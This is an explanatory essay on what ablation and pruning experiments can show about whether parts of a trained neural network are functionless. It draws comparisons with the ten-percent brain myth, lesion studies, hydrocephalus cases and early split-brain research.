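# Can ablation and pruning show that parts of a neural network do nothing?

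## What it would mean for a part to do nothing

Ablation and pruning are two ways of taking parts out of a trained artificial neural network. A researcher who ablates a part switches it off or overwrites its output, then looks at what changes. An engineer who prunes a network permanently deletes weights or larger parts, usually to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs, and sometimes retrains what is left. The counterpart in neurology is the lesion, which is damage to part of a brain or the removal of that part. Neurologists study which abilities patients lose as a result.

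Damage almost anywhere in a brain impairs the patient in some way, which is much of the reason neurologists reject the old claim that people use only ten percent of their brains. Trained networks seem different, since deleting most of their weights often leaves their scores about the same. Whether this shows that the deleted weights did nothing depends on what "nothing" means and on how much the tests covered.

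### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets them by running the network on many examples, measuring the error, and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces it. A neuron is one small step in the calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron with a ReLU can output exactly zero on many inputs. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones.

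Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a block of ordinary neurons, which works on one position at a time. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, and later layers take their inputs from it. Ablating one part can therefore change the inputs to later parts, which may make up for the missing part or go wrong because of it.

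The model's final output is a probability for every possible next token. Researchers often grade these probabilities with perplexity, a score of how badly the model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

### From lesions to ablations

The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He proposed removing components from a system and watching its performance, because even the people who design a system do not always know what each component contributes (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025, *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*). Machine-learning researchers now use "ablation study" loosely, often for experiments in which they leave out a module before training to show that the module was worth adding.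 A network trained without the module may learn the task another way, so these experiments reveal little about what the module did in the original network. The ablations relevant here are performed on a network after it has been trained.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, took this surgical version explicitly from neuroscience. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and then silenced neurons one at a time. The intact network got 94.6% of the test digits right. Silencing one first-layer neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing another lowered it by 1.4. Four of the 20 had effects about as small as 1.4 points, and Meyes and colleagues called them top candidates for pruning.

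*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so anyone who ablates a component has to replace its output with some other value. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, picked at random.

The choice of ablation method can change the answer. Suppose an attention head adds the same value of 100 to the residual stream whatever the text is. Zero ablation removes the 100, which may disrupt every later part that training fitted to it. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which is also 100, and so shows no effect. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) takes this example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. In that paper, mean ablation of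 all the heads in a small transformer's first layer raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. This is decent evidence that the heads' outputs barely depend on the input, but not that the heads could be deleted. Mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate one narrow task.

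Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the rest of the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never came up in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that hurts performance least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, so most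 of the damage measured with these standard methods came from the replacement value.

The problem gets worse as more of the network is ablated. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three replacements agreed to within seven points when the experimenters ablated only the components that mattered for a prediction. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values.

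### Three strengths of "functionless"

Someone who calls a part functionless could be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before it:

- No measured effect: removing the part changes nothing on the inputs and scores that the researcher tested.
- No effect on any input: removing the part leaves the network's output the same for every possible input.
- No effect even after other damage: removing the part changes nothing on any input, whatever else is already gone.

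A network with four neurons is enough to pull these apart. It takes a single number x, and its output is

y = max(h1, h2) + h3 + 0·h4

where h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x), h3 = ReLU(x − 100), and h4 is any neuron you like. Removing a neuron will mean setting it to zero.

Suppose all the test inputs lie between 0 and 10. Then h1 and h2 both equal x, h3 is zero because x − 100 is negative, and h4 is multiplied by zero. So y = x. The table gives the output for one input inside the tested range and one far outside it.

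| Neurons removed | Output at x = 5 | Output at x = 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5 | 200 |
| h1 | 5 | 200 |
| h2 | 5 | 200 |
| h3 | 5 | 150 |
| h4 | 5 | 200 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 50 |

On the tested range, removing any one of the network's four neurons doesn't change its output. A researcher who tested only single removals could truthfully report that the network doesn't need any particular one of them, but deleting all four would make it output zero.

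The null result for h3 depends on which numbers are in the test set. The neuron is dead on the numbers from 0 to 10, meaning that its output is zero for all of them, but it changes the answer for numbers above 100. The result therefore shows only that h3 has no measured effect on the numbers tested.

Removing h1 alone makes no difference on any input, tested or untested, because h2 always supplies the same number. More test data would therefore never reveal an effect. But if h2 is removed first, h1 produces the entire output for every x up to 100, so h1 fails the strongest test. The same is true of h2.

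Only h4 passes all three, because of the zero in the formula. It could fire strongly on every input and track x perfectly and still pass. Someone who recorded the four neurons on the tested range would then see an active h4 and a silent h3, and might easily guess wrong about which of them the network can do without.

The replacement value matters even here. If the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the mean of h1 is 5, and mean ablation turns the output into max(5, x). At x = 2, the network then outputs 5 instead of 2. Setting h1 to zero doesn't change the output on any input, so all of the loss from mean ablation is spoofing. The loss still shows that the rest of the network responds to the value of h1, since no value written into h4 could produce such a loss.

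### Redundancy in real networks

Philosophers of causation have long known the problem with h1 and h2 as overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something whose absence would have changed the outcome, neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, and will miss some kinds of mechanism more than others if training tends to duplicate those kinds. But Mueller also conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel causes in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference by itself.

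Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, have since found something close to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, they identified six neurons, each in a different layer, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". To see how the six work together, they zeroed the other neurons in those layers at the position where the model makes its prediction, except four that matter on a large share of all text. They then removed every possible subset of the six, 64 in all, and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With all six neurons in place, the divergence averaged 0.06. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.07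 when any one of them was removed, but rose to 4.56 when all six were.

Unlike h1 and h2, these neurons are not exact duplicates. One of the six produces most of the group's effect by itself (the divergence is 0.68 with the other five removed), but removing only that neuron changes little. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Removing all six from the otherwise intact model also had a large effect, with a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. This check was needed because the stripped-down layers lacked other neurons that could have helped, which might have exaggerated the joint effect.

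It is unclear how common this is. In another group, which helps copy names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. By contrast, Meyes and colleagues found that silencing two neurons together in their digit network hurt performance more than the sum of the losses from silencing each alone, as one would expect if neurons partly compensate for each other.

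### What a part does and what it is there for

All three senses of "functionless" concern what a part does now, but "function" has another meaning that ablation does not test. For Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system containing it. The analyst chooses the capacity, which for a washing machine could be cleaning clothes or rattling the dishes in the cupboard. The rival tradition ties function to history. On Larry Wright's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarises it, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X being there. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, bases a related notion, "proper function", on the effects that helped a thing's ancestors get copied, so a deaf ear still has hearing as its proper function. Training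 is at least loosely like selection, so *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training error. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, and *Position* (2026), a call for interpretability researchers to study the training process, describes them as "a vestigial remnant of early training". Such a neuron could have been useful earlier in training but have no role now, in which case it would have a function only in the historical sense. From here on, "function" means present causal role unless otherwise stated.

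### Why a loss counts for more than a null result

One input on which ablating a part hurts the network's performance is enough to show that the part contributes, provided the drop isn't merely the result of a badly chosen replacement value. For example, a test at 150 can show that h3 matters there, without testing every number above 100.

A null result covers only the inputs, scores and combinations that somebody tried. h3 shows the gap in inputs. Scores leave a gap because they discard information. For example, if an ablation cuts a model's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 60%, accuracy does not change. Averages can also hide losses behind gains. When Meyes and colleagues silenced one neuron in their digit network, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points. In another case, smaller losses could cancel out the gains and leave overall accuracy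 unchanged.

Combinations of parts are the hardest to cover. Six neurons have 64 subsets, all of which Shilov and colleagues could test, but twenty neurons have more than a million. The six layers in their experiment contain 86,016 neurons, which have far too many subsets for anyone to test them all. Cummins used the kidneys to illustrate the conceptual side of this problem. The function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet a person with a healthy right kidney can do without the left one. If having a function meant being necessary, scientists who discovered the left kidney first would have been wrong about its function only because a second kidney existed.

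An ablation may also fail to remove what it was supposed to remove. A common experiment fits a probe, a simple classifier trained to find some piece of information in a layer's activity, and then deletes the one direction that the probe relied on. If the model still performs its task, this suggests that it never used the information, but only if the deletion erased it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends fitting a fresh probe after the deletion to check whether the information is still there. In the two tasks it examines most closely, bracket matching and parity (whether a count is odd or even), the deletion had not erased the information, so the size of the drop in accuracy did not show whether the model needed it.

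Researchers who study neural networks can at least address these gaps directly. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can measure and change a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, economies or brains. They can remove any combination of parts, put it back, and rerun the same input. For a neuron like h4, they can look at the weight instead of running an experiment.

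Neurologists mostly have to study lesions caused by strokes and injuries, rather than ones they choose. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) describe how this limits what can be inferred in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. If an ability fails only when areas A and B are both damaged, every patient with damage to just one of them looks like evidence that the damaged area is unnecessary. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so some areas are nearly always damaged together and others almost never are. Lesion mapping supports no conclusion about an area that is undamaged in every patient in the sample.

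## The ten-percent claim and the evidence against it

The claim that people use only ten percent of their brains began as a claim about ability. Around 1900 the Harvard psychologist William James told readers and lecture audiences that most people use only a small part of their mental and physical resources. James and another psychologist, Boris Sidis, believed that people have reserves of mental energy that they rarely use, and Sidis raised his son William, a famous child prodigy, partly to test the idea. In *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?*, the psychologist Barry Beyerstein reports that he never found an exact percentage in James, who apparently wrote about undeveloped potential and never about amounts of brain tissue.

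The ten-percent figure came from popular writers. A passage in the 1929 *World Almanac* said that we use about ten percent of "our brain power". In 1936 the journalist Lowell Thomas, in his foreword to Dale Carnegie's self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, credited James with saying that the average person "develops only 10 percent of his latent mental ability". People easily went from this to the claim that we use only ten percent of the brain, which is very different. Someone who never learns the violin has an undeveloped ability, but it doesn't follow that part of their brain is idle.

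Misread neuroscience then seemed to support the claim about tissue. In the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the surface of epilepsy patients' brains during surgery. Some spots produced sensations and others produced nothing, according to *Great myths of the brain*, an extract in The Psychologist from a book by Christian Jarrett. Early researchers called regions where they found no obvious effect of damage or stimulation "silent cortex", and popular writers took "silent" to mean that the tissue had no function. Neuroscientists now call these regions association cortex. According to Lilienfeld in *Uncovering "Brainscams"*, they connect perceptions, thoughts and emotions across the brain. The claim is still common. When Sanne Dekker and colleagues surveyed schoolteachers in 2012, 48% of the 137 in England and 46% of the 105 in the Netherlands believed it.

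### Losses after brain damage

Neurologists see at least some deficit after a lesion almost anywhere in the brain, according to Lilienfeld, and Beyerstein adds that losing far less than 90 percent of the brain is catastrophic. If nine-tenths of the brain, in large continuous regions, did nothing, most small strokes and tumours would damage idle tissue, and most of these patients would lose no abilities.

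The losses can be very specific. The surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, from a patient known as H.M., who was severely amnesic afterwards. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, explains that this case followed from a puzzle among Penfield's patients. Penfield usually operated on only one temporal lobe, and most of these patients had no severe memory problems, but two did. Penfield and the psychologist Brenda Milner suspected that the other lobe, thought to be healthy, was also damaged, and many years later a post-mortem confirmed this for one of the two. So either side can largely cover for the other, much as h1 covers for h2 in the four-neuron network, and how much they contribute together becomes clear only when both are lost.

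The frontal lobes seemed idle for longer. In the late 1930s the psychologist Donald Hebb tested a patient, K.M., before and after surgeons removed a large amount of his frontal tissue, and K.M.'s test scores barely changed. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* reports that Hebb concluded either that the tissue had no effect on K.M.'s mental abilities or that the tests were not sensitive enough. He also studied four patients who had lost their left frontal lobes. None seemed to have lost IQ, though only one had taken the test before surgery, and *Hebb and Cattell* records that he called for new tests with separate measures for different abilities. Many of his contemporaries concluded instead that the tissue had no effect on mental abilities. *Patricia Goldman-Rakic* describes a strong view around mid-century that the frontal lobes played no significant part in cognition.

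Milner found the losses in the 1960s by using different tests. In one of them, the patient sorts cards by colour, number or shape and learns only whether each choice was right. After ten correct choices in a row the rule changes without warning. Patients who lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes completed an average of 3.3 categories before surgery and 1.4 after it. Patients who lost tissue from the back of the cortex went from 4.5 to 4.6. Milner also asked patients to write down as many words as they could with a given first letter, and tested their memory for verbal material. Kolb gives these averages:

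| Measure | Patients without left temporal tissue | Patients without left frontal tissue | Patients without right frontal tissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words written | 57.6 | 35.4 | 56.8 |
| Memory for verbal material | 12.4 | 18.9 | 17.1 |
| IQ | 115.3 | 115.3 | 108.0 |

All three groups had above-average IQs. The left frontal patients produced far fewer words but remembered normally, while the left temporal patients produced words normally but remembered poorly, so the difference can't be explained just by one group having worse injuries. The temporal patients' poor recall also means that one temporal lobe only partly compensates for damage to the other. The right frontal patients seemed unimpaired on these three measures, but when researchers asked them to draw as many different abstract doodles as possible in five minutes, they drew few, repeated themselves, and broke the rule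 against drawing recognisable things.

Lesion evidence is strong against idle regions but much weaker against idle cells. If one neuron in ten did all the work, and these neurons were scattered at random through the brain, a lesion that killed only 100 neurons would miss every working neuron with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 100, or about once in 38,000 lesions. Practically every stroke would still cause a loss, and neurologists would see what they see now. Ruling out this version of the ten-percent claim requires evidence about individual cells, such as recordings from single neurons.

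Ablation is the counterpart of brain damage in a trained network. Researchers can remove a single weight, so they can directly test the version of the claim in which the unused parts are scattered. A brain starts adapting to damage immediately, whereas a network's weights stay the same unless somebody retrains it. A patient tested years after an injury is therefore more like a pruned and retrained network. Because adaptation hides losses, the deficits that remain in patients are stronger evidence that the damaged tissue did something.

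Neurologists refuted the ten-percent myth by observing losses of function. Claims that parts of a network are useless are based on researchers finding no such losses. This evidence is more like Hebb's result with K.M. than like Milner's results, and Hebb recognized that his result had two possible explanations.

### What scans and electrodes can show

Beyerstein also appeals to brain imaging. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a slightly radioactive tracer and locate it by its radiation. Depending on the tracer, the image shows where blood is flowing or where cells are taking up sugar. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which usually rises a few seconds after nearby neurons become more active, because extra blood flows in. Neither method measures neuron firing directly, and one point in a typical fMRI image covers hundreds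 of thousands of neurons.

Brain scan images that show a few bright spots on a grey brain probably help keep the myth going. The bright spots usually mark where the signal was stronger in one task than in another, so the grey parts are not inactive. According to The Psychologist, scans show activity throughout the brain even when people try to think of nothing, and a group of areas called the default mode network becomes more active at those times.

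This evidence refutes the claim that 90 percent of the brain is switched off. It is weaker evidence against the claim that 90 percent of the brain makes no difference, because a patch of brain could, like the neuron h4, receive signals and burn sugar without sending anything onward that affects what the person does. The same problem arises in neural networks, even though researchers can record their activity neuron by neuron and input by input, far more precisely than a scanner can record a brain's. A neuron's activity depends on its incoming weights, so recording it doesn't establish whether the later parts of the network use the neuron's output.

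Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. If a small current in one spot makes a patient's hand twitch, that spot has some route to the hand. The counterpart in a network is to write a value into a neuron and watch the output. Both experiments show what a part can do when forced, which may differ from what it does in normal operation. Beyerstein claims that stimulation has failed to uncover any dormant area, which is hard to reconcile with Penfield's unresponsive spots. But he doesn't need that claim, because the lack of a response is weak evidence that a region is idle. A current applied at one point may be too crude to set off a process that depends on many cells firing in a pattern.

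The argument from localisation is that researchers have spent a century assigning functions to areas of the brain and have no functionless areas left over. The map of those functions comes from lesions, scans and stimulation, so it isn't independent of the evidence from those methods. It adds coverage, but only at the scale of areas, because an area can have a function without each of its cells having one. The equivalent for a network would be a catalogue of what each neuron or attention head does. Knowing what Shilov and colleagues' six neurons do after the word "an" reveals very little about the other neurons in the same layers. A gap in such a catalogue wouldn't show that a part is idle, since the association cortex was once a gap in the map of the brain and was later found to have functions.

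### The cost of idle parts

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless* that the body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses 20, although it makes up only about two percent of the body's weight. If nine-tenths of the brain were idle but used as much energy per gram as the rest, the idle part would use 18 watts. Anyone born without it could live on nearly a fifth less food and would have a smaller head at birth, which makes birth safer. Over many generations, natural selection should have favoured such people.

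This is a good argument against 90 percent of the brain being idle, but not against small amounts of waste. At the same rate, an idle one percent would use 0.2 watts, and natural selection might never remove it. The argument also shows only that brain tissue is useful enough to justify the energy it uses, which could be true of tissue that serves as a spare or is needed once in a lifetime. In *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, the writer Gwern compares brain tissue that some patients can do without to a spare lung or kidney.

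Almost none of this carries over to neural networks. A designer chooses how many layers and neurons a network has, and ordinary training adjusts the weights without changing those numbers. Training reduces an error called the loss. An idle neuron doesn't make the predictions worse, so it adds nothing to the loss. It does use electricity, since standard hardware carries out a multiplication by zero like any other, but the loss doesn't include electricity use.

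Designers do consider what a network will cost, and they compare networks of different sizes before paying for one. This is loosely like natural selection, except that it acts on whole designs rather than particular neurons. Larger networks also tend to perform better, which gives designers a reason to choose them. Gwern argues that the extra size makes learning easier, because a large network nearly always has some weight whose adjustment would help, even though engineers can often shrink the trained network with only a slight loss of performance. If so, parts of a network could be useful during training and unnecessary afterwards. A brain never reaches that later stage, because it has to keep learning for life.

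### What happens to unused cells and weights

In a 1999 book chapter, Beyerstein also argued that brain cells tend to degenerate when they are not used. If most of the brain were idle, autopsies of healthy adults would reveal widespread degeneration, and they don't. This argument applies to scattered cells as well as whole regions, because a pathologist can examine individual cells under a microscope. But it depends on how reliably disuse kills cells. The Psychologist describes how neighbouring systems instead take over brain tissue that loses its function. After an amputation, for example, a touch on the face can produce a feeling in the missing limb, because neurons that serve the face have taken over the area that once served the limb. Either way, inactive tissue does not stay inactive for long. But a cell that fires regularly without influencing behaviour might neither degenerate nor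 be taken over.

A weight in a network has no such fate by default. At each step of the simplest kind of training, the computer applies the update

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is the weight, L is the loss, η is a small number called the learning rate, and ∂L/∂w is the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if w changed slightly. If a small change in w makes no difference to the loss on any training example, the gradient is zero and w keeps its value however long training goes on. Suppose that somebody trains the four-neuron network only on numbers between 0 and 10. h3 outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to its weights don't alter that, so none of its weights ever receives a gradient. The neuron doesn't waste away, and nothing else takes it over.

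Many designers add a penalty called weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight with no gradient keeps 99.99% of its value at each step. It has 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000. This is the closest a network comes to the degeneration of unused cells. However, the neuron still takes up the same space and computation, and a designer can leave the penalty out.

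Weight decay doesn't get rid of duplicates either. Suppose two neurons always produce the same output and feed into the same sum, one through a weight a and the other through a weight b. The result depends only on a + b, but weight decay acts like a penalty proportional to a² + b². If the task requires a + b = 1, then a² + b² is 1 when one neuron has all the weight and 0.5 when the weight is split equally. Weight decay therefore favours keeping both neurons, even though one would be enough.

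Something like the takeover of idle cortex also happens in training. In the four-neuron network, h4 is active but its outgoing weight is zero. The gradient for that weight is h4's activity multiplied by how much the loss would change with the output, averaged over the training examples. Unless this average happens to be zero, the next update moves the weight away from zero and h4 begins to contribute. We therefore shouldn't expect many neurons in a trained network to be active but disconnected, unless somebody has pruned them. But this doesn't happen to neurons like h3 that are dead on the training data, and a neuron that does begin to contribute may contribute too little to matter. The evidence against idle brain tissue therefore gives little reason to expect that networks have no idle neurons.

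### People who seem to have almost no brain

All of this assumes that losing brain tissue harms people, and some well-known cases seem to show otherwise. In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the cavities inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. Doctors usually treat it with a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. Some people with enormous ventricles lead ordinary lives, and if they are managing without most of a brain, then most of the brain looks dispensable.

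The most famous case comes from John Lorber, a British paediatrician. In Roger Lewin's 1980 *Science* article "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Lorber described a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had "virtually no brain". Lorber said the student had about a millimetre of tissue between the ventricles and the surface of the brain, compared with about 4.5 centimetres in a normal brain.

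Lorber did publish a little more on these patients afterwards, although Gwern could find nothing and calls the story suspiciously unverifiable. *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017) draws on a 1983 book chapter by Lorber and a short paper, *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (Jackson and Lorber, 1984). By these accounts, the student had an IQ of 130 at the age of 25, and his brain had an estimated 56% of the normal volume. Lorber stressed that patients like this usually have large heads, so a thin layer of tissue can add up to more brain than one would guess from a scan. The student had also seen a doctor at 20 about a hormonal problem, which answers Hawks's doubt that anybody would order a brain scan because of a slightly large head. He had occasional seizures from the age of 23.

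A brain at 56% of normal volume is still remarkable, but it is far from no brain. Nahm and colleagues had little reason to play the case down, since the Society for Psychical Research funded their review and they present such patients as a puzzle for standard neuroscience. However, the estimate includes structures other than the two hemispheres, and the hemispheres had probably shrunk by more than the total suggests.

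A brain could be 44% smaller in volume without having 44% fewer neurons. Hawks points out that the cortex, the outer layer that holds the cell bodies of its neurons, averages only about two millimetres thick in a normal brain. Hydrocephalus mainly reduces the white matter beneath it, the fibres that connect regions. Hawks adds that scanners of the 1970s could resolve details only down to about a millimetre.

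Animal studies are consistent with this. *Oral antioxidant therapy for juvenile rats with kaolin-induced hydrocephalus* reports thin and broken white matter in hydrocephalic rats but no obvious damage to neurons in the cortex, except where the adjacent white matter was completely gone. *Improvement of cortical morphology in infantile hydrocephalic animals after ventriculoperitoneal shunt placement* found that in kittens with shunts, a compressed cortex still had its layers and its neurons were more tightly packed. In 54 of Lorber's own infants, the tissue around the ventricles was no more than ten millimetres thick, and after treatment 21 of the 54 had brains with no sign of hydrocephalus. Such a recovery seems unlikely if most of the tissue had been missing rather than compressed, although experiments on cats suggest that scar tissue makes up part of the regrowth.

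Still, Gwern notes that few if any high-functioning patients have had detailed scans or a post-mortem, so nobody seems to know how many neurons they lost.

Accounts of these people also focus on the successes, which Hawks compares to studying car crashes through the people who walked away unhurt. Lorber scanned 687 patients, and in 16 of them fluid appeared to fill more than 90% of the skull. Half of the 16 had an IQ of 100 or more. Hawks finds this hard to believe, since only half of the general population scores that high and many of the most severe patients were badly disabled. The reports also give different sizes for this group. Lewin's article put the most severe patients at just under ten percent of the sample, but 16 out of 687 is about two percent.

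The best-known recent case is a French civil servant, married with two children, whose doctors found massively enlarged ventricles when he came in with a weak left leg. According to Science 2.0's *the unusual case of the man with the tiny brain*, he had received a shunt at six months old, and the same weakness had appeared at 14 and cleared up when doctors adjusted the shunt. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) gives his IQ as 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a non-verbal score of 70, though Nahm and colleagues list the overall figure as 70. About one person in twenty scores below 75. The man coped well with his life, but the tests found clear weaknesses, so his case is not a null result. Nobody can tell whether he would have scored higher without the disease.

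The physical evidence in his case is better than in Lorber's because his doctors published modern scans, but it is still weak. Feuillet told New Scientist that the team had not used software to measure the brain's volume, but by eye it looked more than 50 to 75 percent smaller than normal. The scans did not show several deep structures in their usual places. Nahm and colleagues think the fluid had most likely pushed them outward along with the cortex. A 2012 paper that seemed to describe another such patient was probably about the same man, and the journal has retracted it.

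Not every patient had a low IQ. Nahm and colleagues also describe a 44-year-old woman with very severe hydrocephalus who had an IQ of 98, worked as an administrator for a government agency and spoke seven languages. The reply in her case has to be that much of her brain tissue was still there and that her brain had time to adapt. Hydrocephalus often develops slowly, which, according to The Psychologist, gives the brain a chance to find new ways to function.

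Hydranencephaly is a useful comparison because the hemispheres really are absent, apart from occasional scraps of cortex. Consciousness is severely impaired and often barely recognisable, and Gwern found no reports of normal cognition in anyone with the condition.

People who grow up with one hemisphere do much better. Nahm and colleagues describe a ten-year-old girl with no right cortical hemisphere who went to an ordinary school and could ride a bicycle and roller-skate. Compression can't explain her case, because half of the cortex is missing. But her brain developed without that half from early on, like a network trained from the start without one of its modules, so her abilities show little about what a right hemisphere does in a person who has one. Removing or disconnecting a hemisphere later in childhood, to stop severe seizures, is closer to an ablation. According to Hawks, all of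 these patients have some paralysis on the opposite side of the body. He also quotes work by Boatman and colleagues, who in 1999 tested six children after surgeons had removed the cortex of the left hemisphere. All six had developed language normally for at least five years before they fell ill. A year after surgery, they understood speech at least as well as they had just before it, but they struggled to name things and spoke mostly in single words.

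## The corpus callosum: a null result overturned by better tests

Another operation for severe epilepsy leaves both hemispheres in place and cuts the connection between them, to keep a seizure that starts on one side from spreading to the other. Most of that connection is the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres. A few much smaller bundles, called commissures, also join the hemispheres. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, puts the human callosum at over 200 million fibres. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites a 1954 estimate of 170 to 190 million, and Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, gives about 250 million.

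The callosum is the largest bundle of fibres in the brain by any of these figures. Yet for about twenty years the best evidence suggested that people could do without it.

### Akelaitis's patients

In the 1940s Andrew Akelaitis, a doctor in Rochester, New York, examined patients who had had this operation. *Psychobiological Studies Following Section of the Corpus Callosum* (Akelaitis, 1941) reported on ten of them, three with the whole callosum cut and seven with part of it cut. He found psychological changes in two, both of whom had signs of damage to the right hemisphere itself. According to a handbook chapter, *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), he eventually gave many kinds of tests to more than two dozen patients and found no consistent deficit that he could reliably attribute to the cut.

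Akelaitis had a good reason to trust this result over earlier ones. Doctors had reported that damage to the callosum made patients apathetic or forgetful, or left them unable to read, write or recognise objects by touch with one hand. But those patients had tumours, diseased blood vessels or degenerating tissue, which usually also damage the areas around the callosum. Surgery does much less damage to those areas, so if cutting the callosum caused no symptoms, the symptoms in the older cases presumably came from damage nearby. Animal studies seemed to support this, and it became the standard view of the 1940s and 1950s.

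The argument depended on the null result being correct. At least one of the symptoms it was used to explain away, trouble recognising objects in one hand, closely resembles what later experimenters found in patients whose corpus callosum had been cleanly cut.

Meanwhile, nobody could say what the callosum was for. Voneida, in *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, recalls the eminent brain researchers Karl Lashley and Warren McCulloch joking that it exists to spread epileptic seizures, or to keep the hemispheres from falling into each other. Accounts differ on who made which joke.

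### Giving information to one hemisphere only

If the callosum carries information between the hemispheres, an animal needs it only when one hemisphere has information that the other lacks. This rarely happens in ordinary life, so the experimenter has to arrange it. Roger Sperry and his doctoral student Ronald Myers did this with cats and first published the work in 1953.

Each of a cat's eyes sends fibres to both hemispheres, so covering one eye does not limit visual input to one hemisphere. The experimenters cut the optic chiasm, the junction where some of these fibres cross over, which left each eye connected only to the hemisphere on its own side. They then covered one eye and trained the cat to make a particular choice for a reward. Once it had learned, they moved the cover to the other eye and tested it again.

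LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) report in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* that animals with only the chiasm cut did well with either eye, so the untrained hemisphere must have had access to what the other had learned. When the experimenters had also cut the callosum and the other commissures, the animals could not do the task with the untrained eye. The untrained hemisphere then learned the task from the beginning without difficulty, and Voneida adds that the two hemispheres' learning curves were virtually identical. The second hemisphere was therefore neither blind nor too badly damaged to learn.

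The experiment works only because it cuts both the chiasm and the callosum, since either can carry one eye's information to both hemispheres. If only the callosum were cut, both hemispheres would still receive the training directly from the open eye, and the animal would pass. Each route can compensate for the loss of the other, much like h1 and h2 in the four-neuron network.

Colwyn Trevarthen, working in Sperry's laboratory, later taught a monkey's two hemispheres opposite lessons at the same time. He placed polarising filters in front of the monkey's eyes so that each hemisphere saw a different pattern in the same place. He then rewarded one hemisphere for choosing circles over crosses and, on the same trials, the other for choosing crosses over circles. Both hemispheres learned, although the one controlling the hand the monkey used tended to learn faster.

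The chance to test a person came in 1962, when the surgeons Philip Vogel and Joseph Bogen operated on a 48-year-old war veteran who had up to twenty seizures a day. Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962), in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man*, reported that early tests of him tended to support the findings from animals.

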